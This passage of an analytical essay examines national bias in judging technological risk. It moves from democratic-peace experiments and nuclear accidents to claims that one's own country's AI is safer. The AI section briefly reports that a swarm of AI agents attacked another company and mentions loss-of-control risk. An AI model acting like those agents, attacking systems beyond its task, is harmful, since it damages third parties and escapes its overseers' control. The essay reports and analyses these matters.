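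People might respond this way because democracies really are less dangerous to them, or because they favour countries like their own. Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy argued in 2025 that the experiments were largely measuring race. They thought that Americans who read the word "democracy" imagine a mostly white country, and that this makes them reluctant to attack it. Tomz and Weeks (2025), in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*, set the argument out as a sum:

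effect of democracy on support for war = *α* × *β* + *γ*

Here *α* is how much the word "democracy" makes people think a country is white, *β* is how much that belief changes their support for war, and *γ* covers everything else. If either *α* or *β* is zero, race can't explain any of the effect.

Tomz and Weeks found little sign of either. They reread answers from an earlier experiment in which people described the imaginary country in their own words. None of the hundreds of answers mentioned skin colour, and on average fewer than one in twenty people used any term that could refer to race or ethnicity. When researchers asked directly, people did guess more often that a democracy was white. But in experiments by Rathbun and colleagues, people weren't significantly more willing to attack a mostly nonwhite country than a mostly white one, and they were still reluctant to attack democracies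 when they knew the country's racial makeup.

Evidence from China also counts against simple favouritism. *Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* reports a large survey experiment in which Chinese respondents showed the same reluctance to use force against democracies. They can't have been favouring countries with a political system like their own. They may have thought democracies less dangerous, or had another reason to spare them, such as the allies a democracy might have.

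This judgment has a historical basis, because democracies have rarely, if ever, fought wars against each other. But they have often fought countries that aren't democracies. American democracy is therefore some reassurance to a British official but much less to a Chinese one. An American who says that China has nothing to fear because the United States is a democracy is applying the record of peace between democracies to a case it doesn't cover. If he then treats Chinese fear as a sign of bad intentions, he is making Acheson's mistake.

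Regime type can also justify uncertainty about a rival's intentions. If a government makes its decisions in secret and jails journalists who report on them, outsiders can rule out less about its plans. They have good reason to prepare for worse possibilities, but secrecy doesn't make the worst one certain.

### Inference or favouritism?

A judgment about a rival is reasonable if the same evidence would lead to the same conclusion about anyone. The children who explained the Russian trees failed this test, because they knew of an innocent explanation and applied it only to Americans. Someone who distrusts China's government because it censors the press passes if she would also distrust her own government for doing so. She can judge China much more harshly than her own country and still be impartial, since the facts about the two countries differ.

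The rival should also be able to do something that would improve her opinion. In 1956 the Soviet Union announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. John Foster Dulles, Acheson's successor as secretary of state, said he would rather have those men standing guard than making atomic bombs. He had some reason to be skeptical, since the Soviet Union was investing heavily in nuclear weapons. But if an increase in the army and a cut both counted as signs of hostility, no change in the army's size could have shown that the Soviet Union was peaceful.

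Experts on China may have a milder form of this problem. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes a pilot study that asked experts how their assessments would differ if supposed turning points in US-China relations had gone another way. Experts from different schools of thought agreed that, for a number of these events, a different outcome would have done little to change their view of China's present intentions. They may be right that US actions have little effect on China's aims. But leaders caught in a security dilemma would believe the same thing about their rival, because they wouldn't see how much of its behaviour was a response to their own.

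Even a well-founded judgment about a rival supports only some conclusions about its AI. A government's record of repression is good evidence that it would use powerful AI against its own citizens. It is weaker evidence that the government would attack another nuclear power, and it provides little evidence about whether the government's engineers could control the AI.

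## Have states misjudged the safety of their own dangerous technology?

Engineers can lose control of a dangerous technology by accident. Nuclear power is the closest historical test of how well governments foresee this, because officials put their confidence in its safety on record, and accidents later proved some of them wrong. The three best-known reactor accidents happened in the United States in 1979, the Soviet Union in 1986 and Japan in 2011. Soviet officials had treated the American accident as another country's problem, and Japanese officials had done the same with the Soviet one.

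### Soviet reactors after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the reactor's core melted. The commission President Carter appointed to investigate blamed complacency, among other things. It said that after years without any sign of harm to the public, the belief that the plants were safe enough "grew into a conviction" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *The Lessons Haven't Been Learned*).

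Anatoly Aleksandrov, head of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, was the main champion of the RBMK, the type of reactor at Chernobyl. According to the Sakharov Foundation's *The Myths of Yablokov*, the newspaper *Izvestia* quoted him as saying that such an accident could happen only in a capitalist country, where profits came before safety. A Harvard physicist who was lecturing in the Soviet Union that week recalled this more than fifteen years later. He also remembers predicting a really bad accident within a decade if Soviet attitudes to safety didn't change.

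Other accounts make the remark believable. According to American Scientist's *Anatomy of a Meltdown*, the historian Serhii Plokhy describes how Aleksandrov convinced officials that the RBMK reactor was no more dangerous than a samovar. A translated Soviet memoir, Military Review's *Chernobyl notebook. Part 2*, quotes a foreign report that the Academy was assuring the public that Soviet reactors were absolutely reliable.

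Vitalii Skliarov, Ukraine's minister of power, put the odds of a meltdown at "one in 10,000 years" in an interview with Rylskii (1986) in *Peace and Plenty in Pripyat*. Two months later, on 26 April 1986, the fourth reactor at Chernobyl exploded.

One accident doesn't disprove a small probability, but it can make it hard to believe. Skliarov didn't say whether he meant one reactor or all of them. Suppose he meant each reactor, and that by 1986 all the RBMKs together had run for 100 reactor-years (a round number for illustration). The chance of at least one meltdown in that time is

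1 − e^(−yearly rate × reactor-years)

At Skliarov's rate, the chance of a meltdown in 100 reactor-years is about 1%. If the true rate was one in 200 reactor-years, the chance is about 39%, which makes the accident roughly forty times more likely. Before the accident, a good record could hardly have distinguished the two rates, because a reactor type that melts down once in 200 reactor-years has a 61% chance of getting through 100 reactor-years without a meltdown. The American commission had described people taking too much comfort from this kind of record.

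The Soviet record was also worse than it looked. Fuel had been damaged at a Leningrad reactor in 1975 and at Chernobyl in 1982, and tests at another plant in 1983 had shown that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power. In its revised account of the 1986 Chernobyl accident, the International Atomic Energy Agency criticised the lack of feedback from operating experience (IAEA, 1992). Because of secrecy, people running one plant often didn't learn what had gone wrong at another.

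### Did Soviet officials believe it?

Skliarov's interview appeared in a magazine that the Soviet embassy published for American readers, so it is poor evidence of what he thought. At least one official was worried in private. The KGB officer Samoilov (1983) called the Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl plants the most dangerous in the country in a secret note, *Information about Several Problems in the Use of Atomic Energy Stations*. Their design made it practically impossible to build a protective shell around the reactor. He feared a burst cooling pipe, which isn't what destroyed the Chernobyl reactor in 1986, but he was right about which type of plant was dangerous.

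Many Soviet experts seem to have sincerely believed that their nuclear technology was safe. In May 1986 the deputy director of the state nuclear committee said colleagues had been convinced that a disaster like Chernobyl "could never happen" in the Soviet Union, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Great Tension' Among Soviets Reported* (1986). Time's *Soviets Go Atomaya Energiya* reported that Soviet scientists had also dismissed many Western safety devices as unnecessary. Others within the Soviet state had evidence against this belief but too little influence.

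The Soviet Union had probably decided to put containment buildings, massive shells of steel and concrete, around its new reactors before the Three Mile Island accident. Only four months after the accident, Joseph Hendrie, the chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, wrote that the Soviets had more or less standardised on a different reactor with full American-style containment. Some accounts still credit the accident with changing Soviet practice, whatever officials said in public. In the Los Angeles Times' *Moscow Rated Damaged Plant Among Safest*, an émigré physicist said that it had persuaded the Soviets to add the containment buildings.

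Hendrie (1979), then head of the American regulator, judged the Soviet design's safety arrangements "equivalent or better" by US standards. This is a counter-example to national bias, since he was comparing a rival's design with those he was responsible for. He had just talked to Soviet officials about specific pumps, tanks and walls, and people may find it easier to be fair about a rival's equipment than about its character.

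### Western and Japanese reactors after Chernobyl

Nine days after the explosion at Chernobyl, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, were meeting in Tokyo. They fairly criticised the Soviet government for failing to provide prompt information, but they also declared that "Each of our countries meets exacting standards" (Reagan Library, 1986). The United States, a G7 member, had had a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island seven years earlier.

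Japan had proposed the statement. Diplomatic records described by The Japan Times (2017) show that Japanese officials were already worried on 29 April about the accident's effect on their country's nuclear energy policy. Two days later, a secret plan centred on "reaffirming the necessity" of nuclear power, although little was known about the cause of the accident. References to "radiation" and "concerns" were removed from the draft. Other governments had reasons to accept this. The archive's summary of *Chernobyl* (Armstrong, 2017), a minute by the British cabinet secretary, describes the Japanese proposal as "likely to be on lines we wish".

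A Foreign Ministry official who had worked on the summit recalled that nobody in the government or the nuclear industry was aware that Japan's own plants might be dangerous, or that Japan could learn from Chernobyl. If he remembered correctly, the officials in these records were managing public opinion about a danger they didn't think existed, rather than hiding one they knew about. Protecting the policy would also have given them little reason to look for dangers.

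American regulators had studied the Chernobyl accident in more detail before they dismissed its relevance to their own reactors. In August 1986, Soviet experts explained the accident to officials from 47 countries at a meeting in Vienna. Afterwards Harold Denton, who directed reactor regulation at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, said he didn't see "a lot of relevance to American systems". He pointed out that American reactors had containment buildings, unlike Chernobyl's, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Another Chernobyl 'Not Possible,' Soviets Assert*.

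The accident was partly due to human failings, however, and in this respect the Soviet and American cases were more alike. The Chernobyl operators had had little practice on computerised simulators, and American officials at the meeting acknowledged that the same had been true of their own operators before Three Mile Island. Chernobyl had also had the best reliability record of any plant of its kind, and Valery Legasov, the head of the Soviet delegation, thought complacency had contributed to the operators' negligence.

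Legasov told the meeting that a similar accident was not possible anywhere in the world. Less than two months earlier, the head of the Soviet investigation had told the Politburo, the country's leadership, that RBMK reactors were "potentially dangerous" (Savranskaya, 2020, *Top Secret Chernobyl*). The Soviets were making technical changes to the remaining RBMKs, but Denton said nobody yet knew whether these would be enough.

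Some Americans took the Chernobyl accident as a warning, but the United States and the Soviet Union each changed more after their own nuclear accident than after the other's. According to Drollette (2014), the physicist David Albright wrote in 1986 that American engineers might be overconfident, as Soviet engineers had been. When a US safety delegation later visited the Soviet Union, its leader, Fred Bernthal, found the Soviets reassessing their safety much as Americans had after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island (TMI). "We were chastened by TMI," he said in the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Seen Reassessing Nuclear Safety*.

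### Fukushima and the "safety myth"

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and a tsunami flooded most of its backup generators. Three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, which concluded in 2012 that the accident was man-made. The plant's owner, TEPCO, and its regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power, but had done too little about it.

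The commission also said that Japan had failed to learn from other countries. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, American regulators ordered plants to prepare to cool their reactors even if explosions or fires disabled the normal equipment. Japan's regulator knew about these measures but didn't pass them on to the power companies. The commission thought the accident might have been preventable if the companies had adopted them. France had also improved its flood defences after a storm flooded part of its Blayais plant in 1999.

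Kurokawa's foreword to the English edition came closest to blaming a national illusion. He wrote that nuclear power had grown while Japan's self-confidence was soaring, and that a close-knit elite had lost interest in anything "not invented here". He thought this mindset explained how the industry had avoided learning from Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. He also called the accident "Made in Japan" and traced it to obedience, groupism and other habits of Japanese culture.

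The cultural argument is the weakest part of this account. It was missing from the foreword to the Japanese edition, and the political scientist Gerald Curtis objected that blaming culture excuses the people who made the decisions. The commission's own findings support a simpler explanation, which is that the ministry that promoted nuclear power also housed its safety regulator, and the industry had too much influence over both. A Carnegie Endowment report (2012) likewise attributed the accident to failures of regulation and plant design, and argued that Japan had fallen behind international practice.

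National overconfidence could still have made those failures worse. A regulator that depends on the industry has a motive to ignore bad news, and a belief in superior Japanese engineering would have made that easier. The belief was also wrong, because by 2011 Japan was behind some of the countries it had been level with in 1986.

Studying only accidents selects for cases in which confidence turned out badly, much as studying only wars does. All seven governments claimed exacting standards in 1986, and in the forty years since, only Japan among them has had a meltdown at a nuclear power plant, though Italy and Germany have closed their plants. The statement therefore looks much better when judged by all seven countries than by Japan alone. The record shows that a government can be very confident and unprepared at the same time, but not how often governments overrate the safety of their reactors.

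### Where the confidence was justified

Containment made a large difference. At Three Mile Island, where half the core melted, the containment building kept most of the dangerous material inside and nobody died. Chernobyl had no containment building, and the explosion and fire there released an estimated 50 million curies into the air. An editorial in the Los Angeles Times (1986) argued that a building like those required in the United States would probably have prevented the release, and Denton also thought it would have been very effective. They may have been too optimistic, since the explosion threw off a reactor lid weighing about a thousand tonnes.

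Fukushima's reactors had containment, though it was smaller than at many American plants and leaked once the cooling had failed. Chernobyl's one exploded reactor still released about ten times as much radiation as Fukushima's three melted-down reactors, according to NEI's *Comparing Fukushima and Chernobyl*, a fact sheet from the American nuclear industry. Containment was only part of the reason, because Chernobyl's burning graphite also carried material high into the air.

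Openness also mattered to safety. The Soviet physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov thought secrecy had kept Soviet engineers from checking each other's calculations and learning from mistakes. Western governments rightly saw this secrecy as a weakness of the Soviet system. But Japan had a free press, an elected parliament and containment buildings, and its officials still missed or ignored the risk of a tsunami.

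### Near-accidents with nuclear weapons

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the American nuclear arsenal to test two theories about dangerous technology. Some researchers think organisations can run it almost without accidents if they put safety first, install backups and learn from mistakes. Others, following the sociologist Charles Perrow, think serious accidents will eventually happen in complicated, fast-moving systems, because small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw.

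Sagan found many such combinations. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring mistake turned that alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots thought war had begun, but an officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

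Sagan thought the evidence supported Perrow's view. The alarm at Volk Field was itself a safety device, so adding precautions had created a new way for things to go wrong. He also found that military organisations had often played down their mistakes, which made it harder to learn from them. Someone who believes good organisation can prevent accidents can point out that no American nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, and can argue that the officer on the runway shows the system working.

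The absence of an accidental nuclear detonation in the United States rules out a very high risk, but it doesn't show that the risk was acceptably low, since a single accident could kill hundreds of thousands of people. If the chance of a detonation had been 1% a year, the country would still have had about a 45% chance of getting through eighty years without one. At 3% a year, it would have had about a 9% chance.

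Benoît Pelopidas argues in *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017) that people are overconfident about controlling nuclear crises because they don't take luck seriously. Kennedy's skill as a leader can't fully explain why the Cuban missile crisis ended peacefully, because he didn't know about one of the dangers. On 27 October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Historians disagree about how close its captain came to using it.

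This is an illusion of control, but it isn't necessarily a national one. Americans and Russians could both overrate how well the two governments had handled the crisis together. Finding a national bias requires comparing how people judge their own country's weapons with how they judge another country's.

### Whose weapons seem dangerous?

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson made that comparison in *Nuclear Weapons and the Other in the Western Imagination* (1999), written after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. He examined common Western arguments that poorer countries couldn't be trusted with the bomb because they lacked the money and technical skill to keep it safe, their leaders were too impulsive, and deterrence between hostile neighbours would be unstable.

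Gusterson answered that Western countries had experienced similar problems. For example, the United States had lost hydrogen bombs in plane crashes, and its leaders had sometimes considered using nuclear weapons. Western officials and journalists tended to treat such episodes as exceptions at home but as typical elsewhere. He called this pattern nuclear orientalism, after Edward Said's argument that the West defines itself by contrast with an irrational East.

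His essay interprets selected texts, so it doesn't measure how common the double standard was. It also doesn't show that the weapons of new nuclear states were as safe as American ones. It would be unfair to accuse Sagan of treating his own country's arsenal as safe, because his research had exposed American near-accidents. He argued that new nuclear states would probably have accidents too, and that some would lack the money for good safety devices.

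### Ranked first for pandemics

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, two American organisations, published the Global Health Security Index with the London-based Economist Intelligence Unit. It scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9, while the average was 40.2. The researchers warned that no country was fully prepared.

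On 26 February 2020, President Trump held up a chart from the 2019 Global Health Security Index at a press conference and said that the United States was rated number one. By the end of 2021, the United States had reported over 800,000 deaths from Covid-19, or about 2,500 per million people. New Zealand, which the index had ranked 35th, had reported about 50 deaths, or 10 per million.

Comparing just two countries is an unfair test of the index, because New Zealand is a remote island country that could close its borders. Abbey and colleagues (2020) looked at wealthy countries and found that the index did not predict how well they responded early in the pandemic. But Ledesma and colleagues (2023) found that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths, after adjusting for age and unreported deaths. Some of these researchers had worked on the index, which is a reason for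 caution, but the adjustments are sensible because poor countries have younger populations and often record a smaller share of their deaths. The United States still did much worse than its score suggested.

Part of the dispute is about what the index measured. It largely scored capacities that researchers could find in public sources, such as laboratories, laws and emergency plans. It couldn't measure whether a president would follow the plans. The high overall score also hid the United States' poor marks for access to health care and public confidence in government.

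Critics thought the index favoured the kinds of capacity that rich countries have. The organisations behind it came from the two top-ranked countries. This may be a coincidence, since those countries did have strong laboratories and research, but it could also be another case of flattering definitions, even if nobody set out to favour them.

### "Safer than theirs" and "safe"

Trump's statement about the ranking was accurate, but a ranking can't show that any country is ready for a pandemic. Similarly, Denton's point about containment was a good reason to think American reactors were safer than Chernobyl's, but to show that they were safe, he would have had to estimate how often they might fail and how much harm a failure would do.

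A country can have safer technology than a rival and still have more accidents. Suppose each of its reactors has a 1 in 5,000 chance of a serious accident each year, while each of the rival's has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Its reactors are five times safer, but if it has 100 of them and the rival has 15, the country should expect a serious accident about every 50 years and the rival about every 67. The same could happen with any technology that the more careful country uses much more widely.

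A state's technology can also easily be safer than a careless rival's and still be dangerous. After Chernobyl, a Japanese official could correctly say that Japan's reactors were better designed than the RBMK, but that didn't help anyone decide how high to build a sea wall. The American policy analyst Bill Drexel argues that China's safety culture makes AI disasters likelier there. Even if he is right, American AI could also be dangerous, and measuring that danger would require testing American systems and safeguards.

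## Who believes that their own country's AI is the safer one?

Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, came close to stating the whole asymmetry belief in one sentence of his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Alignment risks are the dangers of an AI system pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. He added that even if the Chinese projects avoided these risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. *The Race to What?*, by the educator and debate coach Stefan Bauschard (2026), quotes this passage as an example of what is wrong with American thinking about China. The passage is a useful place to start because Amodei has thought about the dangers of AI for years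 and doubts his own side more than most people who hold the belief.

### The argument at its strongest

Anthropic had made a longer case in May in *2028* (2026), which describes two futures. In the first, the United States tightens its limits on China's access to advanced chips and stops Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. By 2028, American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the second, the United States leaves the loopholes open, and Chinese AI is only a few months behind. Chinese military hackers then get further into other countries' infrastructure, and authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI.

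The case for preferring the first future starts with how dictatorships work. A government that wants to watch and punish millions of people has always needed many others to help, which has limited what it could do. Powerful AI might do the work without them. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies have used facial recognition, biometric records and communications monitoring to repress ethnic minorities. A government that has used weaker AI this way would probably use stronger AI to do more of it.

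Anthropic says less about why elected governments would behave better. The obvious answer is that courts, journalists and voters can stop them, whatever their leaders want. This argument depends on American institutions continuing to work, not on Americans being more virtuous than Chinese people.

Anthropic takes a more qualified position on the risk of losing control of AI. It cites published tests as evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions than American ones, but it also expects American companies to skip precautions if Chinese companies are close behind them. It therefore trusts American developers to be careful only when they have a comfortable lead.

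The paper also says its concern is "any powerful authoritarian political systems", not the Chinese people, and it supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety. Someone who reasons this way would hold an American dictatorship to the same standard.

But Anthropic doesn't apply that standard to the United States for long. In its good scenario, no American company loses control of its AI and no American government abuses it. A paper about policy towards China may not need to discuss those possibilities, but a reader who wants to know whether an American lead would be safe needs that discussion.

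### What American politicians say

President Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow down. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to the journalist Laurie Chen. This is a claim about power, and someone who thought American AI was very dangerous could still agree with it. Trump expressed more confidence in his own side the next day. TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi*, a Polish news report, says he claimed that the only safeguard AI needed was a strong and smart president. That safeguard would depend on voters continuing to choose such presidents.

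Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that there was "no day after tomorrow" if China won (Elgan, 2026, *Let's compete with China on AI social impact*). Amodei's essay cites Bessent to support the view that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, but the two men don't seem to hold quite the same belief. Earlier in the year, Bessent wrote on X that the real threat to AI safety was letting "any nation other than the United States" set the global standard (quoted in Transformer's article on lobbying, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*).

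Taken literally, Bessent's post rules out Britain, Japan and every other ally, so distrust of dictatorships can't explain it. He may have meant only China. But if he meant what he wrote, his belief is about nationality, whereas Anthropic's is about forms of government.

Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, was more specific than Trump or Bessent. Elgan also reports that Coons said the United States couldn't let China get ahead and use AI to improve its weapons and attack American industry online. These would be deliberate acts by the Chinese government. Coons didn't say in this statement whether Chinese developers were more likely than American ones to lose control of their AI.

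### Four claims in one belief

The full asymmetry belief combines four claims, any of which could be true while the others are false. For each claim, the table lists a bias that could inflate it and an earlier case that the bias may have influenced.

| Claim | Bias that could inflate it | Earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Our developers will keep control of their AI | Exaggerated belief in one's control over events | The G7's confidence in its reactors in 1986 |
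| Our government will use AI with restraint | Exaggerated belief in one's own virtue | Israelis and Palestinians each crediting their own side with love |
| Their developers will lose control of their AI | Treating accidents as typical abroad but exceptional at home | Western views of poorer countries' nuclear weapons |
| Their government will abuse its AI | Threat inflation, and failing to see that a rival may be afraid | The US Air Force's estimates of Soviet missiles |

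People who work on the safeguards can most easily overrate the first claim. An engineer at an American company sees the tests her colleagues run and the problems they fix, but she can't see the problems nobody has found.

People who make the second claim often think of uses such as defending allies or catching criminals, and are less likely to picture an official using the same system against a political opponent. Experiments by Baba and colleagues suggest that this tendency may be strongest among people who are narcissistic about their nation.

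The third claim is unusual because, under Moore and Healy's model, knowing little about Chinese laboratories should make Americans less sure of it if AI is hard to control. Americans who are still sure of it either have good evidence or started with a low opinion of Chinese developers.

The evidence for the fourth claim depends on the kind of abuse. Anthropic reports that Chinese military strategists see AI as a way to catch up with the US military and eventually surpass it. Like the missiles discussed earlier, this plan could come from fear as easily as from aggression. But fear of the United States hardly explains the surveillance of minorities in Xinjiang, so the evidence for domestic repression is stronger than the evidence for foreign conquest.

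### How the claims fit together

Bauschard thinks Amodei contradicts himself. In one part of the essay AI may escape human control, and in another it is an obedient tool that China's government could use to dominate democracies. Amodei's wording avoids a strict contradiction, because he describes two ways in which Chinese AI could turn out badly. Its developers might lose control of it, and if they don't, their government might abuse it. The chance that a country's AI turns out badly is then

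chance of losing control + (1 − chance of losing control) × chance of abuse if control holds

Suppose that developers in both countries have the same 10% chance of losing control. If they keep control, the American government has a 10% chance of abusing AI and the Chinese government has a 50% chance (all these numbers are invented). The chance of a bad outcome is 19% for American AI and 55% for Chinese AI, a gap of 36 percentage points.

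If the chance of losing control were instead 80% in both countries, the chances of a bad outcome would rise to 82% and 90%. The Chinese government would still be five times as likely to abuse an AI that it controls, but the gap would shrink to 8 points because governments' intentions matter only if somebody can control the AI.

This supports a weaker version of Bauschard's objection. A person can fear, without contradiction, both that humans will lose control of AI and that a Chinese dictatorship will control it. But the more she expects developers everywhere to lose control, the less she should care whose AI it is, unless she also thinks Chinese developers are much more likely to lose control than American ones.

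### Doubts about one's own side

Amodei makes the first two claims with reservations. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he called it deeply unclear whether our social, political and technological systems were mature enough for the power AI would give them. In the same essay he ranked AI companies as the next danger after authoritarian governments, which he admitted was awkward for the head of an AI company to say. These companies control huge data centres, know best how to use their models, and may be able to influence tens or hundreds of millions of users, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

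Dario Amodei also thinks democracies could abuse AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that he considers mass surveillance and mass propaganda illegitimate when a government uses them on its own people. He wanted new laws to prevent this, or even an amendment to the US Constitution. He also worried that a few people might command a drone army without needing anyone else's cooperation. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, his later essay, from June 2026, again presents the state as both a protector and a possible instrument of tyranny.

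However, the restraint Amodei asks of democracies applies mainly at home. He wants their intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", as The Decoder quotes him. A Chinese official could hardly call an AI benign if its owners planned to use it to weaken his government, though many people would regard that as a good use of AI, and it might help Chinese dissidents. When Americans and Chinese officials disagree about whether American AI is benign, they may partly be disagreeing about whom it should benefit.

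By September Amodei had become more worried about control. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, and said that milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Then companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step. When a company lets outsiders check its precautions, the public has to take less on trust, although the evaluators can still miss things.

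The sentence about risks that American companies are "carefully preventing" is surprising, because much of the essay is about how those companies have failed to prevent them. Amodei may have meant only that American companies try harder than Chinese ones. That could be true, but he would then be claiming that American AI is safer than Chinese AI, which is a much weaker claim than saying it is safe.

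Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has also warned about both American companies and foreign governments. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he named two main risks, that humans might lose control of AI and that one person or company might gain too much power. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind broadly endorsed Amodei's essay, but TVN24 notes that they didn't address his comments on China. Their support is therefore poor evidence that they agree with him about China.

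### Suspicion from the other side

Chinese officials and state media were just as suspicious of Amodei's motives. Chen reported that the state-backed newspaper *Global Times* called his essay a "Cold War playbook" and warned that shutting China out of AI research would make a loss of control more likely. A foreign ministry spokesman said that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global AI governance. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had just accused hostile forces of using AI for propaganda against China. According to TVN24, he named Anthropic's Claude and an OpenAI model as examples of new cybersecurity threats and said that people were using them as weapons. The reports of these replies include no claim that China's own AI was safer, so they are evidence of distrust, but not of a belief that Chinese AI is safer.

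### A belief that pays

Many people who warn about Chinese AI have money at stake. Transformer describes how American technology companies have used the idea of a race with China to get contracts, looser regulation or limits on their competitors. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Two years earlier, he had jogged around Tiananmen Square while trying to win over the Chinese government.

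In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that a California bill on AI safety testing would let China take the lead in AI. The following year, OpenAI sent the Trump administration its proposals for a national AI plan. They mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. They also stated the asymmetry belief concisely, contrasting American AI "built on democratic principles" with authoritarian AI from the CCP.

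The *New Yorker* reported that in 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started a huge government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that could do most of what people can do. He said that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". If the official was right, Altman was inflating the threat, and he may have known that the evidence was thin.

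Companies also draw opposite conclusions from the rivalry between the United States and China. Anthropic says the United States will stay ahead by selling China fewer chips. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says the United States will win by sharing its technology with the world. Each recommendation suits the company that makes it, because export controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and reduce Nvidia's sales. This suggests that companies' interests influence what they recommend, but it doesn't show which policy is better.

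Belief can also come before profit. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in an essay that the survival of the free world depended on beating China to advanced AI. He then started an investment fund that now manages over $1.5 billion and mostly buys shares in energy companies, chipmakers and data centres. He profits if people act on his warning, but someone who sincerely believed it would also invest this way.

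Transformer acknowledges that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Its main funder, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, also funded some of the research groups that shaped American policy towards China. The article criticises those groups' thinking, so it doesn't obviously favour the funder.

A claim that serves a company's interests may still be true. But if a company would call Chinese AI dangerous whether or not it was, its saying so is little evidence either way. Statements that hurt the speaker are more informative. Amodei's warnings about AI companies seem to be an example, since they could invite regulation and scare off customers. But his critics think even these serve Anthropic. According to The Decoder, the AI researcher Yann LeCun accuses the company of stoking fear to get rules that would mainly burden companies that give their models away. Amodei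 denies this.

Interest and bias can also work together. A chief executive who spends years telling officials that his company will keep the country safe may come to believe it more firmly than the evidence warrants.

Transformer's strongest objection to the race story is that a major Chinese plan for AI doesn't mention AGI and focuses on spreading existing AI through the economy. This casts doubt on how urgent the danger is, but it doesn't show that Chinese AI would be benign, because a government that isn't racing to build AGI could still abuse the AI it has.

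### An American debate with a "Chinese" chatbot

Surveys and experiments on ordinary people avoid some of these problems, because the participants don't sell AI. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) changed only the supposed nationality of a chatbot and measured how Americans responded.

The study analysed 403 people from a sample that matched the US population in age, sex and ethnicity. Each participant first rated their agreement with one of two statements, either that some government surveillance is necessary for national security or that social media makes people stupid. Some then read that an American company had developed a new AI model called "DiscoveryAI", and others that a Chinese company had developed one called "ZhengheAI". The descriptions were otherwise the same. After rating how much they trusted the model, participants debated with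 it for three rounds. Both groups were really talking to the same American model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue against whatever they had said.

The Chinese label reduced what the researchers call human-like trust, which covers whether the model is honest and cares about people. The difference was 0.26 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider small. Trust in how well the model worked was the same for both labels.

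The label also made no clear difference to persuasion. On average, participants moved about 10 points towards the chatbot's position on a scale from 0 to 100. No group answered the question twice without the debate, so the chatbot may not have caused all of that movement. But this wouldn't explain why the two labels gave such similar results. The study could reliably detect a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations, so a smaller one could still exist.

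People didn't resist the "Chinese" model in other ways either. The researchers had another AI model read all 1,209 messages from participants without showing it which label each person had seen. Only 10 messages insulted the chatbot or its origin, 4 under the American label and 6 under the Chinese label. Participants conceded points about equally often under both.

The researchers predicted that people who scored high on collective narcissism, here the belief that the world undervalues America, would be especially resistant to the Chinese model. Instead, those people changed their minds slightly less whichever label they saw. Collective narcissism also didn't widen the gap in trust between the American and Chinese models, so it didn't explain, at least in this experiment, why people trusted the Chinese one less.

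The researchers excluded 40 people who couldn't remember the model's name or nationality, which ensured that everyone left had noticed the label. But the message counts imply that 181 people remained in the American group and 222 in the Chinese group. If people forgot one label more often than the other, the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

The topics also had little to do with the rivalry between the countries, and the chatbot was always polite. Americans might respond differently if a Chinese chatbot argued about Taiwan. The researchers also point out that they didn't run the matching experiment in China.

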